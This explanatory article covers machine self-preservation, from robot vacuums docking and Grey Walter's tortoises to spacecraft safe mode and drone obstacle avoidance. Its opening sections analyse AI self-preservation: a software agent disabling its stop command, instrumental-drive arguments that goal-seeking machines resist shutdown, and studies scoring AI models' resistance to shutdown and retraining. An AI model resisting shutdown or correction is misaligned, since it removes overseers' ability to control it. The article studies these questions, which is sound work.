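# Self-preservation and goal-directed choice in machines

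## What it means for a machine to protect itself or pursue an objective

A machine protects itself when its behaviour tends to keep it intact or running, whatever causes that behaviour. A laptop that switches itself off when its processor overheats is a simple case. A more troubling case is a software agent that disables the command meant to stop it. Researchers call this shutdown resistance, which means acting to prevent or delay a shutdown.

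Engineers design some machines to protect themselves. Computer scientists and philosophers have suggested that a machine might also do this without being designed to, because staying on is useful for some other purpose. The two cases can look the same from outside, so much of the debate about machine self-preservation concerns where the behaviour comes from.

### One trip to the dock, four causes

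A robot vacuum cleaning a four-room flat overnight might be halfway through the third room when its charge falls to 18%. It then drives to its charging dock and parks. Some robots on sale already do this. According to iRobot's *i Series Navigation Overview*, a Roomba returns to its base when it senses a low battery, and resumes an unfinished job after 90 minutes of charging.

The simplest explanation is that the robot follows a written rule. An engineer puts a line into the control program, such as "below 20% charge, dock", and the processor checks the battery reading against it. One patent, *Autonomous machine for docking with a docking station and method for docking*, on Google Patents, describes a processor that monitors the power level and starts the docking procedure before the battery runs out. Another, *Autonomous robot auto-docking and energy management systems and methods*, on RPX,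 claims a robot that returns to its base before it has finished the room if it detects a need to recharge. The engineer thought about what happens to a robot with a flat battery, but the robot only compares two numbers, and the rule doesn't refer to that outcome or to clean rooms.

The robot may also make the trip because of its *objective*, the rule that scores outcomes and ranks the robot's options. An *outcome* is a state of affairs or course of events that may follow an action, such as the robot being on its dock at midnight or stranded under the sofa with two rooms still dirty. If the objective gives points for charge, the docked outcome scores higher for that reason alone. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland set up a learning robot this way, with a reward of 100 for any action that immediately connects the robot to its charger and 0 for everything else. The exact wording of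 an objective matters because this reward is for the act of connecting, so a robot could raise its total by backing off and plugging in again, unless the trial ends at the dock.

A machine also needs a way to turn an objective's scores into actions. One way is *search*: generating possible actions or plans, predicting their outcomes and comparing the scores. Suppose the robot's objective counts only the rooms that are clean at breakfast, so charge earns no points. The program generates two plans, one to carry on cleaning and one to dock first. To predict where each leads, it needs a *world model*, which is whatever a machine uses to predict what will follow from its actions. Here that might be a floor plan and an estimate of how much charge the robot uses per square metre of carpet. If the robot carries on, its battery will die in the third room and only two rooms will be clean at breakfast.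 If it docks first, it can go back out and finish all four. The program therefore chooses to dock first, although nobody gave the robot a rule about batteries or points for charging them.

Predictions are rarely certain (the cat may be asleep in front of the dock), so the program would compare plans by *expected value*, the average score of a plan's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The comparison also depends on the *horizon*, or how far ahead outcomes count. With a horizon of ten minutes, docking would only mean ten minutes without cleaning, so the same search would keep the robot on the carpet until the battery died. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off.

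Training can also give a robot a habit. A developer runs the robot, or a simulation of it, through thousands of nights and adjusts its controller so that actions which preceded high scores become more likely. This produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation. For "charge low, dock to the left" it gives "turn left". The robot need not predict anything or compare plans when it acts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with chess programs in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A trained network can propose a move instantly, by what they call a form of implicit planning, whereas a program with explicit search works through a tree of continuations before it moves. Strictly, all four robots have a policy, since a written rule and a search also give an action for each situation, but they produce that action in different ways.

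The causes can combine in one machine. The Auckland robot learns its control rule from the payoff, so points for charge shape its behavior during training, and a habit may drive it afterwards. Watching the robots for one ordinary night therefore reveals very little about why each acts as it does. Their behavior differs when circumstances change, and two imaginary changes show how.

| What produces the docking | Every room is clean, charge is at 15%, and nothing after breakfast counts | Someone has unplugged the dock, and the robot's sensors register it |
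|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Docks | Drives to the dead dock |
| Points for charge, with search | Docks | Looks for another charger, if its model includes one |
| Points for clean rooms, with search | Has no reason to dock; stopping anywhere scores the same | Cleans with the charge it has left |
| Habit from training | Docks, if training included similar nights | Probably drives to the dead dock, unless training included dead docks |

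The robot with the written rule and the robot with the habit can have the same entries in both columns. Telling them apart requires inspecting the program or finding out how the developer made it. Philosophers dispute whether even the searching robot has a goal in any serious sense, but the robots' mechanisms differ either way.

### Survival as an end and as a means

Self-preservation is instrumental when a machine stays intact or running as a means to some other objective. It is final (often called "terminal") when the machine's objective scores staying intact or running for its own sake. The robot that docks so that it can keep rooms clean is an instrumental case. The robot that gets points for charge comes close to the final kind, although strictly its objective scores a battery connection, and survival is a side effect. Neither label fits the written rule or the bare habit very well,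 since a machine can follow either one without consulting an objective when it acts.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, held that agents with no intrinsic concern for their own survival would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, still "care instrumentally to some degree" about it. The conditions carry much of the weight in that claim, and a pair of formulas makes this easier to see. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines a machine with a final interest in continuing as one whose policy maximises

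E[ Σ γᵗ · aliveₜ ]

where aliveₜ is 1 if the machine still exists at time step t and 0 if it does not. Σ adds up the steps and E takes the expected value. The discount factor γ is a number that, when it lies between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so it works as a soft horizon: at γ = 0.9, a step ten steps away counts about a third as much as the present one. A machine with a merely instrumental interest in continuing maximises

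E[ Σ γᵗ · rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward, the points that the objective awards at step t. This is the ordinary formula for any machine that maximises discounted reward. Survival does not occur in it, and Altman has to add in words that survival is useful for collecting the reward. Where it is not useful, as on the night when every room is already clean, the same formula gives no self-preservation at all. Altman's worry is that in most environments the two types can behave in ways that an observer cannot tell apart. Both robots dock at 18%.

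*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes reward from value. Reward is the score for a state itself, while value is roughly the score a machine can expect to collect from that state onwards. The dock has no reward for the clean-room robot, but it has a high value on a busy night. The paper examines what happens when a developer confuses the two. In its example, a woman picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy, and her choice looks the same either way. Common methods that infer an objective from people's choices can make this mistake. Owners might prefer recordings in which the robot docks because clean rooms follow, and the inferred objective might then award points for docking itself, turning a means into an end without anyone intending it.

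Marklund and colleagues also sketch a perverse version, in which people want the machine to shut down and the objective it learns awards points for steps towards shutdown. The machine then has a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps indefinitely. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, which seems a stretch, because staying on is still a means of earning points under a faulty objective.

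People can also deliberately give a machine self-preservation as a final goal. Bengio and colleagues mention that this might be done by people who would be happy to see machines replace humanity, or by well-intentioned people who want to interact with something more human-like.

### What the behaviour preserves

The word "self" can refer to several things in a machine. The cleaning robot has a body, a running program with tonight's map in its memory, and a stored program made up of the files on its chip and on the manufacturer's servers. It also has an objective, which someone could change while leaving the rest alone.

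Ordinary events can affect a machine's running program, stored program, body and objective separately. A flat battery stops the running program and may harm nothing else. An overheating laptop protects its body by ending its running program. A fall down the stairs destroys a cleaning robot's body, but its stored program survives on servers and runs in the next unit made. A software update that awards points for quietness instead of clean rooms replaces the robot's objective without damaging its body.

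For a machine that searches, the instrumental reason to keep any of these depends on what it predicts would happen if it lost them. If the owner has a spare robot, the rooms will be clean either way, so losing the first robot's body barely affects the score. But if the first robot's world model covers updates, it predicts fewer clean rooms after the update to quietness, and the robot's present objective ranks that future low. A machine could therefore have a reason to protect its objective and hardly any reason to protect its body.

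*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a 2013 essay, argues that losing one copy of a system matters less when many copies are running. It argues that each copy will still usually protect itself, because a system can be more certain of its own commitment to its objective than of anyone else's. This reason is weak for identical robots that run the same files, but stronger for copies that keep learning separately.

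Measurements of self-preservation sometimes combine different things a model might protect. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) scores AI models' responses on a single scale from 1 to 10 that covers continued operation, integrity, capabilities, values and goal-structure, and it treats resistance to shutdown, modification, retraining and replacement alike. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch anything worrying, but a model that accepts shutdown and resists retraining could get the same score as one that does the reverse, and the two would need different explanations.

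### What each kind of evidence can establish

A single machine can prove that a behavior is possible, but not that machines in general behave that way. One Roomba returning to its dock, for example, proves that engineers can build a robot that returns to charge. Without the program or its documentation, though, an observer can't tell which of the four causes produces this behavior.

Calculations and theorems derive consequences from assumptions. A calculation of how far a robot travels before it can brake at a staircase is only as accurate as the speed and reaction time used in it. A theorem holds for every machine that meets its conditions, including machines that nobody has built, but the hard part is finding out whether a real robot meets them. A theorem that covers only policies with the highest possible expected value does not establish what a robot with a worse policy will do. Authors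 sometimes state such limits themselves. Marklund and colleagues, for example, write that their first theorem applies only to their example, a world with three states and two actions, and they leave a more general theorem for future work.

Conceptual analysis can show that two descriptions of a machine differ and identify which observation would favour one over the other, but it doesn't provide any observations. For example, saying that a cleaning robot docks because a rule fired is different from saying that it docks because docking leads to clean rooms.

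An experiment shows what one system did under stated conditions, and conclusions about causes or other systems need further argument. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes the self-preserving behaviour reported in experiments on AI agents to goal-oriented activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more cautious. If a test scenario leaves a harmful act as the only way to preserve the assigned goal, a system that takes it may just be solving the problem it was given, and a very conspicuous threat may trigger some simpler pattern of behaviour. This caution seems right, because ruling out an instinct does not show that the system searched for a way to reach its goal. A habit from training would also fit the observation.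 To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to change whether survival serves the goal while keeping the rest of the situation as similar as possible. For example, the experimenter could clean the last room for a cleaning robot, so that it no longer needs to recharge to finish the job, leave its battery at 15%, and see whether it still drives to the dock.

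## Machines built with self-protection written in

Engineers and scientists were building self-protecting machines in the 1940s, long before any machine could arrive at self-protection by searching for a plan. Most of these machines, then and now, use some version of the cleaning robot's docking rule. They differ mainly in what they measure and in how much of the response the designer fixes in advance.

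### The protective loop

A protective loop starts with a measurement, such as battery charge, temperature or the pressure on a robot's arm. The controller compares the reading with a range the designer considered safe. The machine continues its task until the reading leaves that range. The controller then selects a response, which takes over the motors until the reading is safe again.

```
repeat forever:
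    x = read(sensor)
    if x < low or x > high:
        pause(task)
        response = select_response(x)
        carry_out(response)
    else:
        continue(task)
```

Each pass through the loop checks for danger before it does any work, so protection overrides the task. For the cleaning robot, x is the charge, the lower limit is 20% and the response is to dock. If the robot followed these lines exactly, it would leave its dock at 21%, clean for a minute and drive back. Designers avoid this with a second, higher limit for resuming work, or with a fixed charging time like the Roomba's. A machine with several sensors must also rank its responses, because a robot that is low on charge and stuck against a chair leg can't back away and drive to its dock at the same time.

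Like the docking rule, the loop does not represent the machine's destruction or survival, as tampering with the sensor would show. If the battery gauge sticks at 80%, the robot cleans until its battery runs out. If the gauge sticks at 10%, a fully charged robot keeps going back to its dock. The loop protects the machine only to the extent that the reading tracks the danger. Philosophers still dispute whether this kind of feedback amounts to purpose.

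### Grey Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, was showing two small wheeled robots to the press by December 1949. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie. He wanted to find out how much animal-like behaviour a few interconnected parts could produce. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) lists the parts as two receptors, two "nerve cells" and two effectors.

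One receptor was a photocell fixed to the steering column so that it always faced the same way as the single driving wheel. The other was a switch under the shell, which hung on a rubber mount. A bump or a steep slope shifted the shell and closed the switch. The nerve cells were two valves (vacuum tubes that amplify a small voltage), each controlling a relay, an electrically operated switch. The effectors were a driving motor and a steering motor.

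Light on the photocell reduced the current through the first valve. In moderate light the reduction was too small to release the first relay, but the second valve amplified the change enough to close the second relay. Bright light released the first relay as well. The circuit therefore had two thresholds for light level, and the relays' positions set the speeds of the motors.

| Situation | First relay | Second relay | Driving motor | Steering motor | Movement |
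|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed | Loops across the floor, scanning |
| Moderate light | On | On | Full speed | Off | Heads for the light |
| Bright light | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell displaced | Alternates | Alternates | Alternates | Alternates | Pushes and turns until clear |

When the tortoise hit an obstacle, the shell switch fed the second valve's output back into the first valve, which turned the amplifier into an oscillator. While the amplifier oscillated, the tortoise could not steer by the light. Walter had wired in an override that gave obstacles priority over light.

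Walter's tortoise could recharge itself without a battery gauge. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. Holland (2003) explains in *The first biologically inspired robots* that the tortoise's amplifiers grew weaker as its battery ran down. When the battery was fresh, the lamp was bright enough to release the first relay, and the tortoise veered away. Once the battery was low, the lamp no longer released the relay, so the tortoise drove into the hutch. The charger held it there until the battery was full, and then the lamp repelled it again and it left.

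The design is elegant, but it isn't clear that it ever worked. Holland found no record of the whole cycle running with complete success. Long-exposure photographs, with candles fixed to the shells to trace the paths, show Elsie entering the hutch from two starting points. Elsie clearly drove towards the lamp, but a tortoise with a healthy battery might also do that from a distance. A BBC newsreel of the time described Elsie as running home when its batteries began to fail, but Holland thinks somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight run for the camera.

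*Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) reports that neither a restored original nor the modern replicas changed their response to light when the battery ran low. It suggests that fine adjustment of the relays and the right room lighting might produce the change. It also quotes a 1951 article in which K. H. Fletcher gave a different explanation, that the weak battery could no longer turn the steering motor. On either account, the changed response was a side effect of low voltage that Walter had put to use.

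Walter wrote that, left to themselves, most of the tortoises would "perish by the wayside", having used up their energy looking for light or struggling with obstacles and each other. The ranking of responses may have contributed to this, since a tortoise stuck against a table leg could not respond to the hutch lamp however low its battery was. The lamp also set the original hutch on fire. A tortoise charging inside would have detected the flames only as light, and the charger would have kept it from moving. The replacement hutch had a lamp, but nobody ever fitted it with a charger.

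### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, completed the homeostat in March 1948 and intended it as a model of how animals adapt. An animal has what he called essential variables, quantities that must stay within limits for it to survive. The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnets' deflections represented these variables. A run succeeded when all four magnets came to rest near their central positions.

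Each magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water between two electrodes. As the magnet swung, the wire picked up a different voltage, and the unit sent out a current roughly proportional to the deflection. This current passed through coils in the other three units and pushed on their magnets. Each connection had a polarity setting, which fixed the direction of the push, and a fraction setting, which fixed its strength. Some combinations of settings produced currents that brought a nudged magnet back to the centre, while others produced currents that pushed the magnets further and further out.

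An ordinary regulator with bad settings would stay in that second condition. In the homeostat, a magnet that swung about 45° from the centre closed a relay, which moved a stepping switch to its next position. This replaced some of the unit's settings with values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the new values were no better, the magnet stayed out and the switch moved again. Once a set of values brought the magnet back, the relay opened and the switch stopped. Ashby called a system *ultrastable* if it keeps changing its own settings until it becomes stable. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) calls the arrangement double feedback, because one loop connects the system to its surroundings and another changes the settings of that loop when an essential variable goes out of bounds.

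In most of the tests, the operator deliberately disrupted the homeostat. In one, a single unit fed its output back into itself and the operator reversed the connection. The magnet swung away, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When the operator reversed the connection again, the switch went through three useless settings before the fourth brought the magnet back. In another test, which nobody had thought of until the machine was finished, the operator tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fibre attached, but it became unstable when the operator removed the fibre. Adapting to new conditions could therefore make the machine fail in the old ones. The switch also kept no record of settings that had worked before, so a disturbance that returned could start the search again.

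Ashby compared his machine, the homeostat, with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, the wrong way round, an ordinary autopilot makes every small roll bigger and never stops doing so. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until it reached a limit, and would then start trying other settings. The plane would stay outside its limits during every unsuccessful trial, and each trial could make things worse. Ashby therefore required the limit that triggers a change to lie well inside the fatal limit, so that the machine had room for failed trials.

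The number of trials the machine needs depends on how its parts interact. Suppose each unit has an even chance of landing on a good setting in each trial. If the units hardly affect one another, each can settle separately in about two trials. If all the units have to be right at once, four units need 16 trials on average, and twenty need about a million. The homeostat's units did affect one another, so a change in one could upset another that had already settled. Its four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations, which would take four and a half days to try at one a second. Ashby pointed out that ultrastability spares the designer a great deal of work, since a system of a thousand variables might need only about six specifications instead of a thousand. Some of that work is done instead through trials, which the machine must survive.

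The cleaning robot that searches for a plan can reject a bad option after predicting where it leads. The homeostat had no world model, so it had to try each setting for real. But it could deal with disturbances Ashby had not considered, as the glass fibre showed, provided they moved a magnet and some available setting could correct them. Ashby's later law of requisite variety generalises this need for a suitable response. Short circuits burned out parts of the machine during construction, and a relay that responds to a 45° swing gives no warning of those. Ultrastability widened the range of responses, but Ashby still had to choose the variables that triggered them.

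### Watchdogs and safe mode

A protective program can't work if the computer running it freezes. Engineers often guard against this with a watchdog timer, a counter that runs separately from the main program. It might count down from one second, and the program resets it each time it completes a cycle. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the processor. The restart gets the machine working again, but it ends the running program and loses whatever the program held in temporary memory. Because the watchdog measures only the time since the last reset, it offers no protection against a program that gets every calculation wrong but still resets the counter on time.

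NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode at Jupiter on 18 October 2016. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported in *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby* that, according to early indications, a software performance monitor had made the onboard computer reboot. Juno restarted successfully, but its instruments were off and it missed the science planned for that orbit's close pass. Controllers confirmed on 24 October that it had left safe mode, JPL reported in *NASA's Juno Mission Exits Safe Mode, Performs Trim Maneuver* (2016).

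*Safe mode* is a state in which a spacecraft suspends nonessential functions, looks after its power and communications, and waits for instructions from Earth. The New Horizons probe entered it on 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, gives the sequence from NASA's briefing:

- On 3 July, engineers loaded the commands for the flyby onto the backup computer.
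- On 4 July, the main computer was writing the same commands to its flash memory while it compressed scientific data for storage. The two jobs together overloaded the processor. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, stopped its observations and entered safe mode.
- At about 2 p.m. Eastern time, controllers lost the signal from the main computer. They regained contact through the backup at 3:15 p.m., according to Astronomy.
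- On 6 July, NASA announced that observations would resume the next day.

A signal from New Horizons took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so the switch was over long before anyone could have helped. NASA concluded that the cause was a timing flaw in the commands sent to the spacecraft, which had no hardware or software fault. The mission still lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, because of the protective response and the mission leaders' decision to concentrate on recovery instead of restarting the instruments early.

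For the flyby itself, engineers used an "encounter mode", in which a fault like this one could not put the spacecraft into safe mode. Instead, the computer would restart and resume its timetable. This took about seven minutes, so the planners spaced the critical observations seven minutes apart and duplicated the most important ones. New Horizons would pass Pluto only once, so for those few days the observations took priority over waiting safely for help. Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics similarly ranks self-protection below other rules: a robot must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with keeping humans from harm or obeying their orders. On New Horizons, engineers could change the ranking, and nothing in the program would prevent the change.

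NASA's Juno spacecraft went into safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, about an hour before its closest approach to Jupiter and again 45 minutes after it (JPL, *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, 2025). Both times it rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth. Early indications were that it had been flying through Jupiter's radiation belts. Detecting an anomaly was enough to trigger the response, so the spacecraft did not have to identify radiation as the cause. Designers who build in a monitor to check that the computer is working properly can catch problems whose causes nobody listed, as long as those causes disturb its operation in a way the monitor detects.

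### Damage reflexes in robots

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots that feel almost no pain fail to protect themselves from damage, so a scientist adds pain as an automatic safeguard. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) begin *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* with this story and build an automatic safeguard without claiming that their robot feels anything. They covered an industrial arm with ten air-filled pads and measured the pressure in each. The controller has three states. In the first, the arm does its task. If the pressure in any pad rises by more than 6 hectopascals (about the pressure under six centimetres of water), the controller enters the second state, interrupting the task and withdrawing the arm. In the third, it returns the arm to its position before the contact, and the task then resumes.

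The researchers convert the rise in pressure into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. The gain stays at 0 up to 6 hectopascals, climbs to 0.35 at 12 and reaches 1 at 20. In one version of the reflex, each joint's movement is the gain multiplied by a weight for the part of the arm involved and by the joint's maximum range. A press of 9 hectopascals on the forearm gives a gain of 0.175. The elbow has a weight of 0.8 and a maximum range of 146°, so it bends by about 20°.

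The team compared this with a simpler reflex that moves four joints by fixed amounts wherever the contact occurs, and with one that moves the touched pad directly away from the contact. The 15 people who tried the robot rated the fixed movement best of the three for feeling safe and natural, perhaps because it was predictable. That doesn't mean it protects the arm best, since it always moves in the same direction and could drive the arm into an object pressing from the other side.

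In *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot finger that checks whether contact exceeds a safe limit right next to the sensor. The fingertip sensor uses a camera to record how a soft pad deforms, and a chip turns the image into a map of depths. A circuit checks each depth as it leaves the chip and, if one exceeds a set limit, triggers the motor without involving the robot's main computer. The researchers pressed a pin into the sensor and filmed the result at 480 frames a second. The finger began to move an average of 28.3 milliseconds after contact, compared with 169.9 milliseconds when a desktop computer made the decision. The motor accounted for 18.1 of the 28.3 milliseconds. The researchers cite 65 to 137 milliseconds for the human withdrawal reflex. The desktop version used the same motor but a different, commercial touch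 sensor, so the difference can't all be credited to moving the computation.

City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announced a skin with a similar reflex. According to TechSpot, the skin also monitors its own condition. Each sensor sends a regular pulse even when nothing is touching it, and if the pulses stop, the system marks that patch as damaged or disconnected, much as a watchdog treats a missed reset as a fault. In a test, an arm covered with the skin recoiled from excessive pressure. Whalen reports in *The Debrief* that the skin comes in magnetic patches that a person can replace after damage, and that contact at several points at once can still confuse the system.

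These reflexes all respond to touch, but heat can also damage a robot. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes an arm that reacts to heat. A temperature difference across a thermoelectric material generates a voltage, and if the voltage passes a threshold, the arm makes a predetermined movement. A soldering iron resting lightly on the pressure-sensitive arm might melt its covering without reaching the 6 hectopascals needed to trigger its reflex, while a blow from a cold hammer might not trigger the heat sensor. An engineer who foresees both dangers can fit both sensors, each with its own threshold and response, but neither arm can add the sensor it lacks.

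## How sensing and reaction time limit self-protection

Fast machines have to detect a danger while they still have room to brake or turn, because a drone that responds only after touching a wall has already crashed. Responding after contact may be enough to prevent damage when the touch is gentle, as when a robot finger pulls back 28 milliseconds after touching a pin.

### The stopping condition

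Suppose a delivery robot is moving at speed v when its sensors detect a wall at distance d. The *latency* t is the time between an event and the start of the machine's response to it. During that time the robot keeps its speed, so it covers v·t. It then brakes at a constant rate a. Its speed reaches zero after v/a seconds, and its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The robot stops in time if

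v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed, √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

| Sensing range d | Braking a | Latency t | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m/s² | 0 s | 10.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 9.5 m/s |
| 10 m | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 7.8 m/s |
| 20 m | 5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 13.7 m/s |
| 10 m | 10 m/s² | 0.1 s | 13.2 m/s |

If this robot already reacts in 0.1 seconds, a computer with no latency would add only half a metre per second to its safe speed. Doubling the sensing range would add more than four metres per second, and doubling the braking would add nearly as much.

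Latency matters more for a machine with short range and strong brakes. With a range of 1 m and braking of 50 m/s², a robot without latency could also travel at up to 10 m/s. With 0.1 seconds of latency, its limit falls to 6.2 m/s, and with 0.5 seconds, to 1.9 m/s. This robot can brake to a stop from 10 m/s in 0.2 seconds, so a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 50% to its stopping time. The first robot needs two seconds to brake from the same speed, so the same delay has little effect.

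The formula assumes that the obstacle stays still. If a person walks towards the first robot at 2 m/s, its safe speed with 0.1 seconds of latency drops from 9.5 to 7.7 m/s. This lower speed ensures only that the robot will have stopped by the time they meet, so the person could still walk into it.

### Latency and range in drones

A drone can swerve past an obstacle instead of braking. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed a robot that wants to reach its destination as soon as possible and therefore never slows down. It reaches an obstacle at range R after R/v seconds. In that time it has to react and move sideways by some distance s. If it accelerates sideways at a for half of that distance and brakes for the other half, the movement takes 2√(s/a) seconds, so the highest safe speed is

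v = R / (t + 2√(s/a))

*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) applies this formula, with the 2019 paper's camera latencies, to a drone that detects obstacles at 2 m, accelerates sideways at 10 m/s² and has to move 0.8 m. A single ordinary camera, with a latency of 26 milliseconds, allows a safe speed of up to 3.38 m/s. An event camera, in which each pixel signals changes in brightness as they happen instead of the camera capturing complete pictures, has a latency of 7 milliseconds and allows 3.49 m/s. The faster sensor raises the safe speed by about 3%, while doubling the detection range would double that speed. For a drone that could accelerate at 200 m/s², switching cameras would raise the limit from 13.1 to 15.0 m/s, or about 14%.

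The sensor accounts for only part of a drone's latency. *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras* (Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza, 2020) describes a drone that dodged thrown objects using event cameras, which react within microseconds. According to Mandaokar and Rinner, its software collected the cameras' events in 10-millisecond windows and took another 3.5 milliseconds to process each window. *Towards Low-Latency Event-based Obstacle Avoidance on a FPGA-Drone* (Bonazzi, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that cut the total to about 2.14 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond to collect the events.

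Noisy sensors cause delays too, because software may need several readings before it can treat an obstacle as real. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) tested this in simulation by placing a pole 1.5 m wide 6 m in front of a drone. One program built a map of its surroundings and then planned a route, which took 65 milliseconds per image. With perfect distance readings, it avoided the pole in every run at speeds up to 5 m/s. With readings from simulated stereo cameras, it crashed in every run at 5 m/s and above, because it needed two or three observations to add the pole to its map and by then it was too close. A neural network trained on noisy images took 10 milliseconds per image and had no crashes at speeds up to 7 m/s with either kind of reading.

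Mandaokar and Rinner's drone uses radar, which measures an obstacle's speed directly and works in darkness and smoke. They threw balls at it in 20 indoor flights with a safety rope and in outdoor flights without one, which called for 39 dodges. The drone avoided every ball, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. A small onboard computer processed each radar reading in about 14 milliseconds. Indoors, the median time from first detection to the dodge command was 75 milliseconds, because the software usually tracked the ball for a while before it triggered. Moving out of the way then took about a third of a second.

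They conclude that range matters more than latency. The event-camera drone of 2020 dodged from about 3 m, while theirs started at an average of 8 to 9.5 m when hovering outdoors. At their highest closing speed, reacting 10 milliseconds later lets the object get only 15 cm closer. This is convincing for a drone that needs a third of a second to move aside, but a slow sensor can also shorten the useful range. When they replayed recorded throws using only every third radar reading, detection came later, and the number of throws that triggered early enough to guarantee a dodge fell from 283 to 183 out of 300. Most of the losses were tennis balls, which are hard to detect by radar.

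The perfect record in flight deserves some caution. With no failures in 59 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. When the researchers kept the drone stationary and only computed the dodge, 89% of throws triggered one, compared with 70% for tennis balls in smoke. None of the flights took place in smoke, and the indoor flights used only the basketball, which had the best trigger rate.

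*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera-only collision-avoidance system for aircraft that worked in flight tests at closing speeds of up to 144 km/h. At that speed, the gap would shrink by 3 m during 75 milliseconds of latency. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) reports real flights in which a drone avoided obstacles in low light, using a network that turns event-camera images directly into flight commands.

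### States with no way out

LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. It will hit the wall in about 0.07 seconds. Even if it reacted instantly, it would have to brake at 193 m/s², nearly 20 times the acceleration of gravity, to stop in time. It therefore cannot avoid the collision, even though it is still undamaged.

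In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama define an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever path the robot follows. The state includes the robot's speed and direction as well as its position, so a robot at the same position can be safe at 1 m/s and certain to collide at 10 m/s. Whether a collision is inevitable also depends on how the obstacles will move.

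A *viable state* is one from which at least one available course of action avoids damage. The term comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed for systems that have to stay within limits. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, give the standard definition. Let K be the set of acceptable states, such as every state in which the robot is not touching anything. The *viability kernel* of K is

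Viab(K) = { x ∈ K | there is a control u such that φ(t, x, u) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0 }

Here x is the starting state, u is a complete sequence of commands, and φ(t, x, u) is the state the system reaches at time t by following u from x. A state belongs to the kernel if some sequence of commands keeps the system acceptable forever. LaValle's vehicle is in K but outside the kernel.

*Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) uses the term *capture basin* for the set of states from which a system can reach a target while staying within acceptable limits on the way. A cleaning robot, for example, must reach its dock before its battery runs out. If it uses 1% of its charge for every 2 m, a robot with 18% left can drive 36 m. If the dock is 40 m away, the robot can no longer reach it, even though it is still cleaning normally. The rule "below 20%, dock" relies on the designer's assumption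 that the dock will never be more than 40 m away.

Engineers can calculate the boundary of the viable states by *reachability analysis*. One method starts by dividing the possible states into a grid, for instance with distance from a wall along one side and speed along the other. The program marks as lost every cell in which the robot has hit the wall. For each remaining cell, it then predicts where each available action would lead after a short time. If every action leads to a lost cell or into the wall, the program marks that cell as lost too. It repeats this until a complete pass marks no new cells, and the unmarked cells are the viable ones.

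Suppose the delivery robot brakes at 5 m/s², each time step lasts 0.1 s, and there is no latency. At 5 m/s and 0.4 m from the wall, the robot travels 0.475 m in the next step even under full braking, so the first pass marks this state as lost. At the same speed and 0.8 m from the wall, full braking leaves it 0.325 m away at 4.5 m/s. The first pass has already marked that resulting state as lost, so the second pass marks the 0.8 m state too. Further passes extend the lost region for 5 m/s until it reaches 2.5 m from the wall, which is the braking distance v²/(2a). To include latency, the engineer adds to the state any commands that have not yet taken effect.

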